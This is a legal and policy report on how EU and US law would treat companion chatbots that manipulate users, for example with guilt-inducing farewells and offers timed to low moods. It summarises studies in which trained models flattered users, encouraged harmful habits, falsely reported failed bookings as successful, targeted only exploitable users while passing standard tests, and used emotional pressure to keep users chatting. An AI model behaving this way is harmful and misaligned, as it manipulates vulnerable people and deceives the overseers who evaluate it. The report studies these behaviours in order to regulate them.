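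The wording supports both sides. In ordinary English, "purposefully" describes what people do, not what software does. The French "délibérément" and the German "absichtlich" suggest a human decision even more strongly, and all the language versions have equal authority. But the sentence is about an AI system that deploys techniques, and it doesn't mention a person who must have chosen them.

The drafting history is also mixed. *Regulating AI* (Zhong, O’Neill and Hoffmann, 2024) reproduces the Commission's original text, which banned subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, and the Parliament's June 2023 amendments. The Parliament replaced "in order to" with "objective" or "effect", which strongly suggests that it did not want to require an intention to distort. But it also added "purposefully", without explaining in the text whose purpose it meant.

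The Commission's reading seems better, mainly because the Act elsewhere accepts that a system can have objectives nobody gave it. But a court could take "purposefully" literally without being obviously wrong. If the user were fourteen, an authority could avoid this argument by relying on the exploitation ban, which does not contain that word.

Adult users may also have a way around the intent requirement. The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category to which the word "purposefully" does not apply, and notes in paragraph 73 that a system may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance. A chatbot that falsely claims to be lonely could fall into that category if the claim misleads the user.

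### The exception for incidental behaviour

A company whose model learned to manipulate will probably rely on the Commission's exception for "merely incidental" behaviour, which applies only to providers that took appropriate precautions.

The Guidelines do not define "incidental". It cannot just mean "unintended", because the exception would then exempt manipulation that a system learns without anyone intending it, which the Commission says the ban covers.

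A more workable test would be whether the behaviour helps the system reach the goal the company trained it for. If a chatbot imitates a clingy character from a novel once in ten thousand conversations, and this doesn't affect its score in training, the behaviour is incidental. But if farewells that make users feel guilty raise retention, and the company rewards retention in training, then training has selected for those farewells and the company can hardly call them an accident.

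The provider's precautions also matter. Paragraph 95 recommends clear disclosure of what a system can do, user controls, compliance with other laws and adherence to industry standards. In the Commission's example of the well-being chatbot that encourages dangerous exercise, it is enough for the ban to apply that the chatbot can distort behaviour harmfully and the provider failed to take suitable measures. A real dispute would therefore be more about what the company tested than what it intended.

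### How training produces manipulation nobody asked for

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formal account of how training on human preferences can strengthen a behaviour that no one requested. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model, before this training, gives reply y to message x. Let r(x, y) be the score that the training process gives that reply, and let β measure how hard training pushes toward high scores. In the idealised case, the trained model gives reply y with probability

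π(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore reweights replies that the model could already give. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the replies that contain it tend to carry more of the exponential weight.

This effect can be strong. Suppose the model answers 5 per cent of goodbyes with guilt, each of those replies scores one point more than any other reply, and β is 3. Each guilty reply then gains a weight of e³, or about 20, relative to the rest, and the share of goodbyes answered with guilt rises from 5 to about 51 per cent. This can happen without any engineer writing or even thinking of such a message, as long as the model occasionally produces one, which is likely for a system trained on a vast amount of human writing.

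The theorem covers any measurable behaviour, but Shapira and colleagues' experiments concern sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They found that the learned scores were often higher for agreement, and that this shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they examined. They also derived a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible. A company could probably penalise guilty farewells in a similar way, but it would have to identify them first.

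An earlier experiment was closer to the example assistant. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They tested it in therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions. Within a few rounds, its replies encouraged users' harmful habits and reported failed bookings as successful, because those replies got better ratings.

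In the therapy setting, they then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. The model learned to recognise those users from details about them and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

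Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but started subtly talking users out of them.

The experiment used simulated users and models that are now old, and the researchers wrote the rule by which the vulnerable users rewarded bad advice, so it cannot show how often commercial training has this result. But it shows that the result can occur without a malicious developer, and that a company could miss it despite running reputable general tests. Under the Commission's exception, a provider whose only precaution was a standard benchmark would therefore have a weak claim to have taken appropriate measures.

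### The GPT-4o withdrawal

OpenAI had this kind of problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model was too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions in ways the company had not intended.

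OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of users made the sycophancy worse.

Before the launch, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the formal evaluations looked good, a small group of users liked the new version in a trial, and OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The company decided to launch. The rollout finished on 25 April. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and it began the full withdrawal the next day.

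Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI wanted to manipulate anyone, so the ban would be hard to apply here if it required a human purpose. On the Commission's reading, the argument would be about what OpenAI could have foreseen and what precautions it took. The quick withdrawal would help the company, but the missing test would count against it. An authority would also need proof of distorted decisions and significant harm, which the account does not provide.

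The episode matters more for companies that came later. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for training language models to serve users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding affirmation and cites the withdrawal as a sign that sycophancy is not a rare edge case. A developer that rewards approval or retention today will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen emotional pressure.

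### Where knowledge matters in consumer law

Neither EU nor American consumer law requires intent for a misleading practice, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) did not add such a requirement when it reviewed an FTC order against Intuit over advertisements for free tax software. An FTC judge had found the advertisements likely to mislead a significant minority of consumers. The appeals court held that the agency could not constitutionally decide such a claim in its in-house tribunal, because it resembled a fraud claim. According to JD Supra, the FTC pointed out that its claim, unlike common-law fraud, required no proof of fraudulent intent. The court considered that difference too small to matter for the constitutional question.

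Knowledge matters when the FTC seeks refunds. To obtain them under Section 19 of the FTC Act after an in-house order, the agency must convince a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. The Intuit decision makes the in-house order itself harder to get in deceptive-advertising cases.

The statutory text on govinfo sets two standards for civil penalties. The one that covers ROSCA and violations of FTC rules requires actual knowledge or knowledge "fairly implied" by the circumstances. The maximum penalty rose to $53,088 per violation in January 2025, according to the National Law Review.

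Without a rule, the FTC must show both that the company actually knew its conduct was unlawful and that the agency had already condemned such conduct in a final order. Settlement orders do not count, so the FTC could not rely on its settlement with Epic Games.

Executives have a further defence. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Corpay, Inc* (2026), a fuel-card company lost on all five counts of deceptive and unfair conduct. The court upheld four of them against its chief executive but sent the fifth back, because the FTC had not established that he had "some knowledge" of the conduct. That count concerned cards advertised as "Fuel Only", a label described as a "misnomer" in the company's own training slides. A chief executive is thus not automatically taken to know what others in the company know. It would be even harder to show that an executive knew of a behaviour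 that a model had learned and no employee had noticed.

Intent can also affect the fine under the AI Act, because Article 99 lists whether a breach was intentional or negligent among the factors authorities consider.

### Three versions of the example assistant

Suppose first that the company writes the retention appeals into the assistant's instructions, telling it to say that the nights are long without the user whenever she says goodbye. A person has chosen the technique, so it is used "purposefully" on any reading of the word, and the behaviour is plainly not incidental. The company could still win on distortion or harm. In the United States, the instruction would be useful evidence of what the company wanted, but a civil penalty would still require a rule or an earlier order that covered the conduct. ROSCA would provide such a rule only if the appeals obstructed cancellation.

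In this report's original example, the company chose a retention metric as the training target, and the assistant learned through training to appeal to users' guilt. On the Commission's reading, the ban can apply because those appeals serve the company's target. If the law requires a human to have chosen the technique, the company has a good defence.

An authority might argue that the company had indirect intent, like Bentham's hunter. A company that rewards retention and little else knows that emotional pressure is one likely way to achieve it, particularly since De Freitas and colleagues published their audit of farewells in 2025. But indirect intent usually depends on what someone actually knew, and a small developer may never have thought about emotional pressure. The Commission avoids that inquiry by considering whether the company took sensible precautions, which here would include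 testing how the assistant says goodbye to users who seem lonely as well as to the average user.

In the remaining version, a product manager at the company reads some conversations, sees the appeals, notices that fewer people are cancelling, and decides to change nothing. A person has then chosen to keep the technique, so even a strict reading of "purposefully" should cover it. The ban applies to the use of a system as well as its release, so the choice still counts if it came after launch. If an authority can obtain the manager's messages about the decision, it could use them as the FTC used Amazon's internal documents.

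OpenAI, by contrast, launched its update despite its testers' unease but withdrew it once the problem was clear. A harder case is a team that sees cancellations fall after an update and never looks into why. If companies were liable only for manipulation they noticed, they would have a reason not to read the conversations. The Commission's insistence on precautions largely removes that incentive, and the American standard of "fairly implied" knowledge may reduce it where a rule applies.

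### The ruling that would settle the question

To test whether the law requires intent, a case would need appeals that a model had learned, no sign that anyone at the company had noticed them, and strong evidence that they had distorted users' decisions and caused significant harm. A judgment about appeals that were scripted or that a company knowingly kept would leave the question open, because a human purpose would be present anyway.

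If the company challenged its fine, the national court could ask the EU's Court of Justice whether "purposefully" requires that a person chose the technique, or only that the system's training favoured it. The Court of Justice might also have to decide whether the exception for incidental behaviour is valid, since it appears in the Guidelines and not in Article 5, and which side must prove that the precautions were adequate. If the Court required a human choice, authorities could still use the ban against manipulation of adults that was scripted or knowingly tolerated. For manipulation that a model had merely learned, they would have to rely on the ban's separate category of deceptive techniques, or on consumer law.

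## Material distortion: which decision changed, and compared with whose?

Even when intent does not matter, an authority has to link the example assistant to a decision its user made. The UCPD and the AI Act share a test for this, called material distortion. The practice must appreciably impair the user's ability to make an informed decision and, as a result, cause her to decide differently.

An authority needs both an impaired ability to decide and a changed decision. A supermarket that moves the chocolate to the till changes what people buy, but few lawyers would say it impairs their ability to decide. A confusing contract may leave a customer badly informed about terms she would have accepted anyway.

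### From consumer law to the AI Act

The UCPD's test concerns consumers' "economic behaviour" and their "transactional" decisions. Lawmakers copied the definition almost word for word into the AI Act's manipulation ban but dropped both adjectives. Because the two definitions are so similar, the European Commission treats the directive and its case law as a source of inspiration for interpreting the Act (paragraph 80 of the Guidelines).

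The Commission sets a fairly high threshold, requiring a substantial rather than minor impact on behaviour (paragraph 76). It also describes the impairment as a reduced ability to make "informed and autonomous decisions" (paragraph 78), although Article 5 mentions only informed ones. The word "autonomous" matters for a guilt-inducing goodbye. When the chatbot says that the nights are long without her, the woman in the example still knows what the product is, what it costs and how to close it. If the test covered only informed decisions, the company could argue that the message left her ability to decide intact.

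The UCPD's rules on aggressive practices offer another way to challenge pressure of this kind. They concern freedom of choice and cover harassment, coercion and "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to put pressure on her. It is hard to argue that a company has such power over someone who started using its chatbot yesterday. The argument is more plausible if the chatbot has been her main confidant for six months, though a court would have to accept that emotional dependence can give a company power over its customer.

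### Why a likely effect is enough

An authority applying the UCPD has to establish only that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it changed any actual customer's mind. The Commission cites the Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *Canal Digital Danmark* for this. The company, a satellite broadcaster, had advertised its television packages with a prominent monthly price and a much less prominent half-yearly charge for the card that decoded the signal. The Danish court had to assess whether advertisements like these were likely to lead an average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have taken.

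The Commission carries this approach over to the AI Act, where it accepts evidence that distortion is likely and does not require proof that it has happened (paragraph 84).

A company facing the AI Act's highest fines would have good reason to object that the Act's wording differs from the UCPD's. The UCPD expressly covers practices that are "likely to" distort behaviour. In Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the words "reasonably likely" apply to the significant harm, not to the distortion. Read literally, the provision requires either that distortion was the objective or that it actually occurred. Although the point is open, the Commission's reading makes more sense of a law meant to prevent harm, since an authority could otherwise act on a probable injury only after the distortion had taken place.

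### Staying, confiding and renewing

Suppose that one evening the woman stays in the chat for another twenty minutes, tells the chatbot something she has told nobody else, and lets her subscription renew at midnight. The UCPD treats these acts differently.

Renewing a subscription is the easiest choice to classify as a transactional decision. The directive defines a transactional decision as any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right. Deciding to do nothing also counts, so a customer who lets a subscription run on has made a transactional decision.

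Staying in the chat counts as a transactional decision only if the term is read more broadly. The Court of Justice began to read it that way in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), after an Italian shopper went to a supermarket for a laptop advertised at a special price and found that it was not available. The court held that transactional decisions include those directly related to a purchase, such as the decision to enter the shop. The Commission's Guidelines on the AI Act cite the case on a different point, but this holding is more useful here.

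The Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD extends this reasoning, counting clicking on a link, viewing advertising and continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as transactional decisions. By that standard, staying in a chat after saying goodbye also counts. However, the guidance does not bind courts, and they have a reason for caution in applying the supermarket case here. A shopper enters a shop to buy something, whereas a subscriber who has already paid may gain or lose nothing financially by continuing to chat. The connection to a transaction is clearer when the app shows advertising or charges per message.

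Confiding a secret is the hardest to classify as a decision about a product. An authority could argue that the woman is supplying personal data, which has commercial value, particularly if the company later uses it to time an offer. But people do not usually think of telling someone about a divorce as a decision about a product, and a court may not either.

Under the AI Act this problem largely disappears, because any decision counts. The European Commission even includes the formation of opinions and beliefs (paragraph 78). Besides people who take a different decision, it mentions people who "behave in a way" they otherwise would not have (paragraph 77). That addition could matter for conduct (c), because the woman probably never decided to give up her friends. She answered a message late, then skipped a dinner, and after a few months she had fewer plans with them. If the Act required one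 identifiable decision, the company could say that there was none.

Under the wider notion, an authority must also link the decision or behaviour to significant harm, which twenty extra minutes are unlikely to cause.

### The average person and the person the message was written for

Consumer law usually assesses a practice by how an average consumer would react to it. An authority judges what a typical reaction would be. The European Commission explains in a footnote to paragraph 80 that this is not a statistical test, so the authority does not have to prove that a given percentage of people were misled. The Commission advises authorities to consult behavioural research when making this judgment.

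Critics had long objected that real people are less sensible than the law's average consumer. The Court of Justice partly accepted this objection in *Compass Banca* (2024), which concerned an Italian bank that sold personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority thought that customers who signed for both at once might wrongly believe the loan depended on the insurance, and it wanted a pause between the two signatures. The court kept the average consumer as the standard but said that such a person's ability to decide may still be impaired by constraints such as cognitive biases, the predictable errors people make when they judge quickly or are swayed by how a choice is presented.

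The judgment helps anyone bringing a case against a chatbot company, because the company can no longer answer that a careful adult would ignore emotional pressure. But an authority still has to show that, in the particular circumstances, the bias was likely to change what a reasonably careful person did. The court also held that offering the loan and the insurance together was not automatically an aggressive practice.

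A chatbot that adapts to each user may affect only a few of them. Williams and colleagues' model, for example, targeted only the few simulated users who rewarded it. An authority that averaged over all the users of such a system would find almost no effect, even if every targeted user had done something they would not otherwise have done.

Under paragraph 81 of the European Commission's Guidelines, authorities assessing a system that affects a group should start from the average individual within the group it targets. If that is difficult or ineffective, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised, they may assess the case from the perspective of specific individuals. The Commission bases this on Article 5's reference to the behaviour of "a person". The UCPD contains no similar permission. The UPC case shows that misinforming a single customer can be a commercial practice,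 but authorities still judge its effect by a general standard.

The individual perspective creates uncertainty for companies. A developer can test a farewell message on a thousand typical users before release, but not on everyone who will eventually read it, so one person's unusual reaction could decide whether the product was legal. This uncertainty is a weaker objection when a company's system profiles each user and acts on that profile, because the company has already found it worthwhile to treat users as individuals.

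Courts would have trouble with it too, because nobody can observe what this woman would have done on the same evening without the plea. A judge could compare her with similar people, which returns to a group comparison, or with her own history. Her own history is a more promising comparison for a chatbot than for most products. If the chatbot answered some of her goodbyes with guilt and others neutrally, the court could compare how long she stayed on each kind of evening. That comparison could mislead, though, because the chatbot may have used guilt mainly on evenings when she was already inclined to stay.

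A workable compromise would be to define the group by the system's behaviour. If a chatbot sends pleas mainly to people it infers to be lonely, the relevant person is the average member of that group. The UCPD already refers to the average member when a company directs a practice at a particular group, so this would not require a new principle. Companies could also test for distortion in advance, because they can find out which users receive the pleas.

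### What the farewell study found

The best evidence of changed behaviour is still the study of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of real conversations on three systems contained a farewell. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest ones. An app that reacts to goodbyes therefore reacts disproportionately to its most engaged users.

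In the audit, two of the researchers sorted the replies to 1,200 farewells into six tactics. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 43 per cent for farewells that drew a manipulative reply, but the counts for the individual apps do not support it. Five apps produced manipulative replies, 374 out of 1,000 in total, which matches the 37.4 per cent in the main text. Including the 200 harmless replies from Flourish lowers the share to 31 per cent.

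De Freitas and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis methods published beforehand. In the first, participants talked to a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a prepared goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one that used one of five tactics. They could then leave or stay for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, other participants read a short exchange containing one of the same tactics and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

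| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond: insistent questions | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
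| Fear of missing out: a hint of something more | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint: the user may not go | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used several tactics. The widely repeated claim that manipulation raises activity "up to 14 times" comes from the messages sent after the chatbot hinted at something more. That ratio is measured from a tiny base, and in absolute terms the tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds.

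The researchers also measured four feelings that might explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, probably because they were telling the chatbot off, but it did not explain why they spent more time. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, which weakens any argument that they did so because they liked what the chatbot was giving them. Guilt did not explain it either, even when the chatbot said it needed them. De Freitas and colleagues had expected the result for guilt, because people usually feel guilty toward someone they are close to and the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

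The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared 5 minutes of prior conversation with 15, and the hint worked equally well after both. This suggests that the curiosity tactic works without a relationship. The experiment provides little evidence about guilt, which it did not test, and none about relationships of six months.

The strength of this work as evidence of distortion is that it assigned participants at random. People who received the neutral farewell show what the others would probably have done, which is the comparison the legal test requires. The weakness is that people may stay a little longer without changing their minds. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant said again that they were leaving, and many were simply being polite. Someone who says goodbye a second time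 has been delayed but has not changed her decision to leave.

The results also show a tension between the two parts of the legal test. The hint of something more changed behaviour the most, yet readers were no more inclined to quit an app that used it than one that said a neutral goodbye. An authority could easily show that it affects what people do, but might struggle to show that mild curiosity impairs anyone's ability to decide. Impairment is easier to argue for coercive or needy replies, but they changed behaviour less. In a summary of an April 2026 talk, De Freitas and colleagues add that people who perceive manipulative intent become less likely to stay out of curiosity, so the least noticeable tactics may also be the most effective.

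None of the experiments adapted anything to the user. Everyone in a group received the same sentence, however they felt. The experiments also ended within the session, so they cannot show whether repeated pleas affect a renewal, a friendship or next week's use of the app.

### A chatbot that read heart rates

A small experiment comes closer to emotional adaptation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people talked to a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In each of four conversations, the chatbot argued against one of the person's opinions on a subject such as education or social media. In two of the four, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

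Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adaptive version as more persuasive (3.75 versus 2.33 on a seven-point scale). Over all four conversations, participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

This is the first result discussed here in which a chatbot's influence grew when it had access to a user's bodily state. But the adaptive chatbot received both the data and an instruction to adapt, while the other received neither, so the experiment cannot show whether reading people correctly made the difference. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more statements, which alone could have made it sound more convincing. Wei and colleagues treat heart rate and pupil size as ambiguous clues and did not test whether the model inferred anyone's emotions accurately.

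After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the adaptive version's lead in the ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. There was no clear sign that its influence on their opinions also shrank. The order of the conversations may explain part of the change, since the disclosure always came halfway through. If a larger study found the same pattern, it would mean that telling users about emotional adaptation lowers their opinion of it more than it reduces its influence on them. That would weaken the defence of companies that rely on a disclosure notice.

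### Why political persuasion is a poor substitute

Two much larger studies from 2026 measured how far chatbots change people's opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

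A chatbot company could cite this as evidence that hidden influence hardly works. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world.

The other study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found stronger effects, including on how much people gave to charity. It compared AI systems with laypeople, champion debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 conversations, and the AI systems changed opinions more than every group of humans. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

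When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Neither study estimates what a companion chatbot can do. In the covert experiment, the chatbot could argue only when a particular policy came up, which may not have been often, while a companion chatbot can express attachment to its user in every conversation. The participants also began with a view that the chatbot opposed, whereas a lonely person may have no settled view about how much time to spend with a chatbot.

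The influence also works differently. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage largely to the amount of information it supplied. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups, and an AI limited to human speed and message length did no better than coached debaters. A message such as "I need you" contains no checkable claims. The participants were also strangers to their persuader, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective.

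Fading effects are weak reassurance for the same reason. The researchers held one conversation and then left people alone for months, while an AI companion can renew its influence every night.

Results about opinions or donations also do not reliably predict effects on other behaviour. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of chatbot avatars promoting environmentally friendly habits, cautions that effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured attitudes and actions separately for this reason and found sizeable effects on actions. But giving away part of a bonus that a researcher has just handed over is very different from keeping a subscription or cancelling dinner with a friend.

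The persuasion studies are more useful for showing that a large change in behaviour is not necessarily a distortion. The 21-point shift came from an open attempt to persuade. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation much as the Commission does. On that distinction, the more effective of the two chatbots in the covert experiment was probably the more lawful one. The distinction is less clear in practice, because participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. False claims can impair people's ability to make an informed decision even when the attempt to persuade is open.

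### The goodbye message

For conduct (a), the decision is whether to end the chat. This counts as a transactional decision under the Commission's 2021 guidance and is clearly a decision under the AI Act. The example assistant's message most closely resembles De Freitas and colleagues' "emotional neglect" reply, which kept people in the chat about 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. That is a minor influence on an average adult who is new to the chatbot, and a single such message would probably not meet the material distortion test under either law.

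The authority has a stronger case if it treats the messages as one practice and judges that practice by its effect on users who have talked to the chatbot for months. These users might feel the guilt that the experiment's participants did not. The case would be stronger still if the messages affected whether these users renewed, because nobody disputes that renewing is a transactional decision. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the published experiments neither confirm nor refute it.

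An authority should rely on the larger effect of the curiosity tactic only if the company's chatbot used that tactic, because the two tactics work through different feelings and one produces almost four times as many messages as the other.

### The offer timed to a low mood

Conduct (b) has the opposite problem. Buying a more expensive plan is a transactional decision under any interpretation, but no experiment described here tested whether people buy more from a chatbot when it times an offer to their mood.

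The authority also has to compare the woman with similar users who saw the same offer at a time unrelated to their mood. Comparing her with someone who never saw the offer would only show that advertising works. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 4 in 100 of those similar users upgrade, compared with 6 in 100 users who see the offer when they are low. The timing then accounts for two of the six purchases, or one in three, provided that it didn't deter anyone who would otherwise have upgraded.

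If the woman had to prove that the timing changed her own decision, those figures would not be enough, because she would more likely than not have upgraded anyway. They could be enough under the likely-effect test, since timing that produces a third of the sales is evidently capable of changing what customers do. The choice between a general test and an individual one could therefore decide the case.

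The company could reply that the timing only brought purchases forward, which would be true if the comparison group caught up within a month. A change in timing alone still counts in principle, because the UCPD covers whether, how and on what terms a consumer buys. But it would be a much less serious distortion, costing her perhaps one month's difference in price.

The remaining obstacle is proving impairment. A sad person can still understand a price, so the authority would have to fall back on arguing that the company hid the reason for the timing. Under *Compass Banca*, even a careful person's judgment can be impaired, which helps the authority, but it would still need evidence that hers was.

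### An experiment that would settle the factual question

A convincing test would spend at least several months following consenting adults who already use a companion chatbot. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of three versions. The first would always say goodbye neutrally. The second would send pleas when it inferred that the user was lonely. The third would send each user as many pleas as a matched user of the second version received, but at random times. Researchers could vary the timing of paid offers in the same way.

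Existing studies lack the third version. If people in the second group stayed longer or renewed more often than people in the third, the adaptation to emotion would be responsible. If the second and third groups behaved alike and both differed from the first, the pleas would work as an ordinary dark pattern and the emotional inference would add nothing. If all three groups behaved alike, the claim of distortion would be seriously weakened.

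To study impairment as well as changed behaviour, researchers could ask users each week how much they intended to use the chatbot and whether they planned to renew, then compare the answers with what users actually did. They could then explain the timing of each offer and let people cancel for a full refund. A customer who keeps the upgrade after learning this was probably not badly misled. Many cancellations would suggest that the missing information mattered, though the refund would have to be equally easy to get for people whose offers came at random.

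The sample would have to be large. By a standard approximation, each group needs about 16 · p(1 − p) / d² people, where p is the average share who buy and d is the difference to detect. Distinguishing 4 per cent from 6 per cent would take roughly 1,900 people per group. If only one user in ten responded to the timing and the researchers averaged over everyone, the difference would shrink to 0.2 points and each group would need about a hundred times as many people. An experiment that recruited typical users could therefore miss a strong effect among lonely users.

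Deliberately making lonely people feel guilty for months would also be hard to justify to an ethics committee. Researchers could instead take an app that already sends guilt-inducing messages and switch them off for a random half of its users. This would expose nobody to new pressure, and any company that tests its chatbot's farewells on live customers could run the experiment.

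## Vulnerability: fixed groups or passing states of mind?

If guilt-inducing goodbyes work mainly on lonely people, it matters whether the law gives lonely people extra protection. Vulnerability can mean belonging to a recognised group, such as children or people with disabilities, or being in a temporary state that anyone may enter, such as grief, loneliness or exhaustion. *Protecting Vulnerable People*, an announcement from the ASA, Britain's advertising regulator, covers both kinds, with children and recent bereavement as examples.

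Marketers were interested in passing states of mind well before chatbots. *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* (Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, 2021) describes a marketing firm that recommended advertising beauty products to women on Monday mornings, because it had found that they felt less attractive then. Facebook allegedly let advertisers reach young users when they felt insecure and stressed. The Monday advice relied on how women felt on average, whereas an emotion-adaptive assistant can respond to one person's mood at a particular moment.

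### The groups in the AI Act

The exploitation ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The European Commission accepts that vulnerability can be emotional as well as cognitive or physical, but the person must be susceptible because they belong to one of those groups (paragraph 102). Age covers everyone under 18, as well as older people whose cognitive capacities have declined. Disability means a long-term impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders someone's full participation in society. Examples of a social or economic situation include extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority.

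*Targeting on the Basis of Emotions as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (Cartwright, Hyde and Leesakul, 2023) describes two earlier drafts of the ban. The Commission's draft covered only age and disability. The Parliament's draft added social and economic situations, which the final text kept, and "known or predicted personality traits", which it dropped. A personality trait is not a passing mood, but the dropped words might have covered a user whose chatbot had predicted that she was prone to loneliness.

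The Commission excludes loneliness because it interprets "specific" as referring to a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. The condition need not be lasting, since temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness may qualify (paragraph 109). The ban may therefore protect someone who lost her job last month but not someone who has been isolated for ten years. This is hard to reconcile with the ban's purpose, and ten years of isolation is a social situation in the ordinary sense of the words. A court could disagree with the Commission, because the exclusion appears only in its Guidelines. But almost everyone is lonely at some point, and a ban with such high fines needs limits that companies can recognise.

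Treating loneliness under the manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) instead makes a case considerably harder to prove. Suppose the example assistant sends the same guilt message to a 15-year-old and to a lonely woman of forty. In the woman's case alone, the authority must also prove that the assistant used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, which reopens the dispute about "purposefully", and that her ability to decide was appreciably impaired. Her loneliness still counts as evidence, because under paragraph 125 a manipulative technique may work by using a particular weakness, but the authority must still prove both elements.

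### Groups and misfortunes in consumer law

Article 5(3) of the UCPD applies when a practice is likely to distort the economic behaviour of only a clearly identifiable group. The group must be particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", in a way the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee. The authority then judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group rather than on the average consumer.

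Lawyers disagree about whether the list is complete. Ondrejová argues in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* (2025) that it is, because the directive fully harmonises national law, which prevents authorities and courts from adding grounds. She would exclude financial distress, unemployment and digital vulnerability. The Commission's 2021 guidance treats the list as indicative and describes vulnerability as "dynamic and situational" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2022).

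Ondrejová has the better argument on the wording, but her own reading of "infirmity" is generous. It includes depression, addiction and the death of a loved one, for which she cites a 2015 judgment of the Czech Supreme Administrative Court about people arranging a funeral. It even covers passengers stranded at an airport. If infirmity covers these cases, it can probably include severe exhaustion, though ordinary loneliness is doubtful.

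The requirement of a "clearly identifiable group" may be a greater obstacle. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde point out that a company may target people by combining many characteristics or by automatically testing what works on each person, which leaves no obvious group. The Dutch consumer authority has suggested that one person can be the target group when a company personalises a practice for that person alone. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde doubt this, because the directive refers to a group. Personalisation does make it easier for an authority to show foreseeability, since a company can hardly call a vulnerability unforeseeable when its own data reveal it.

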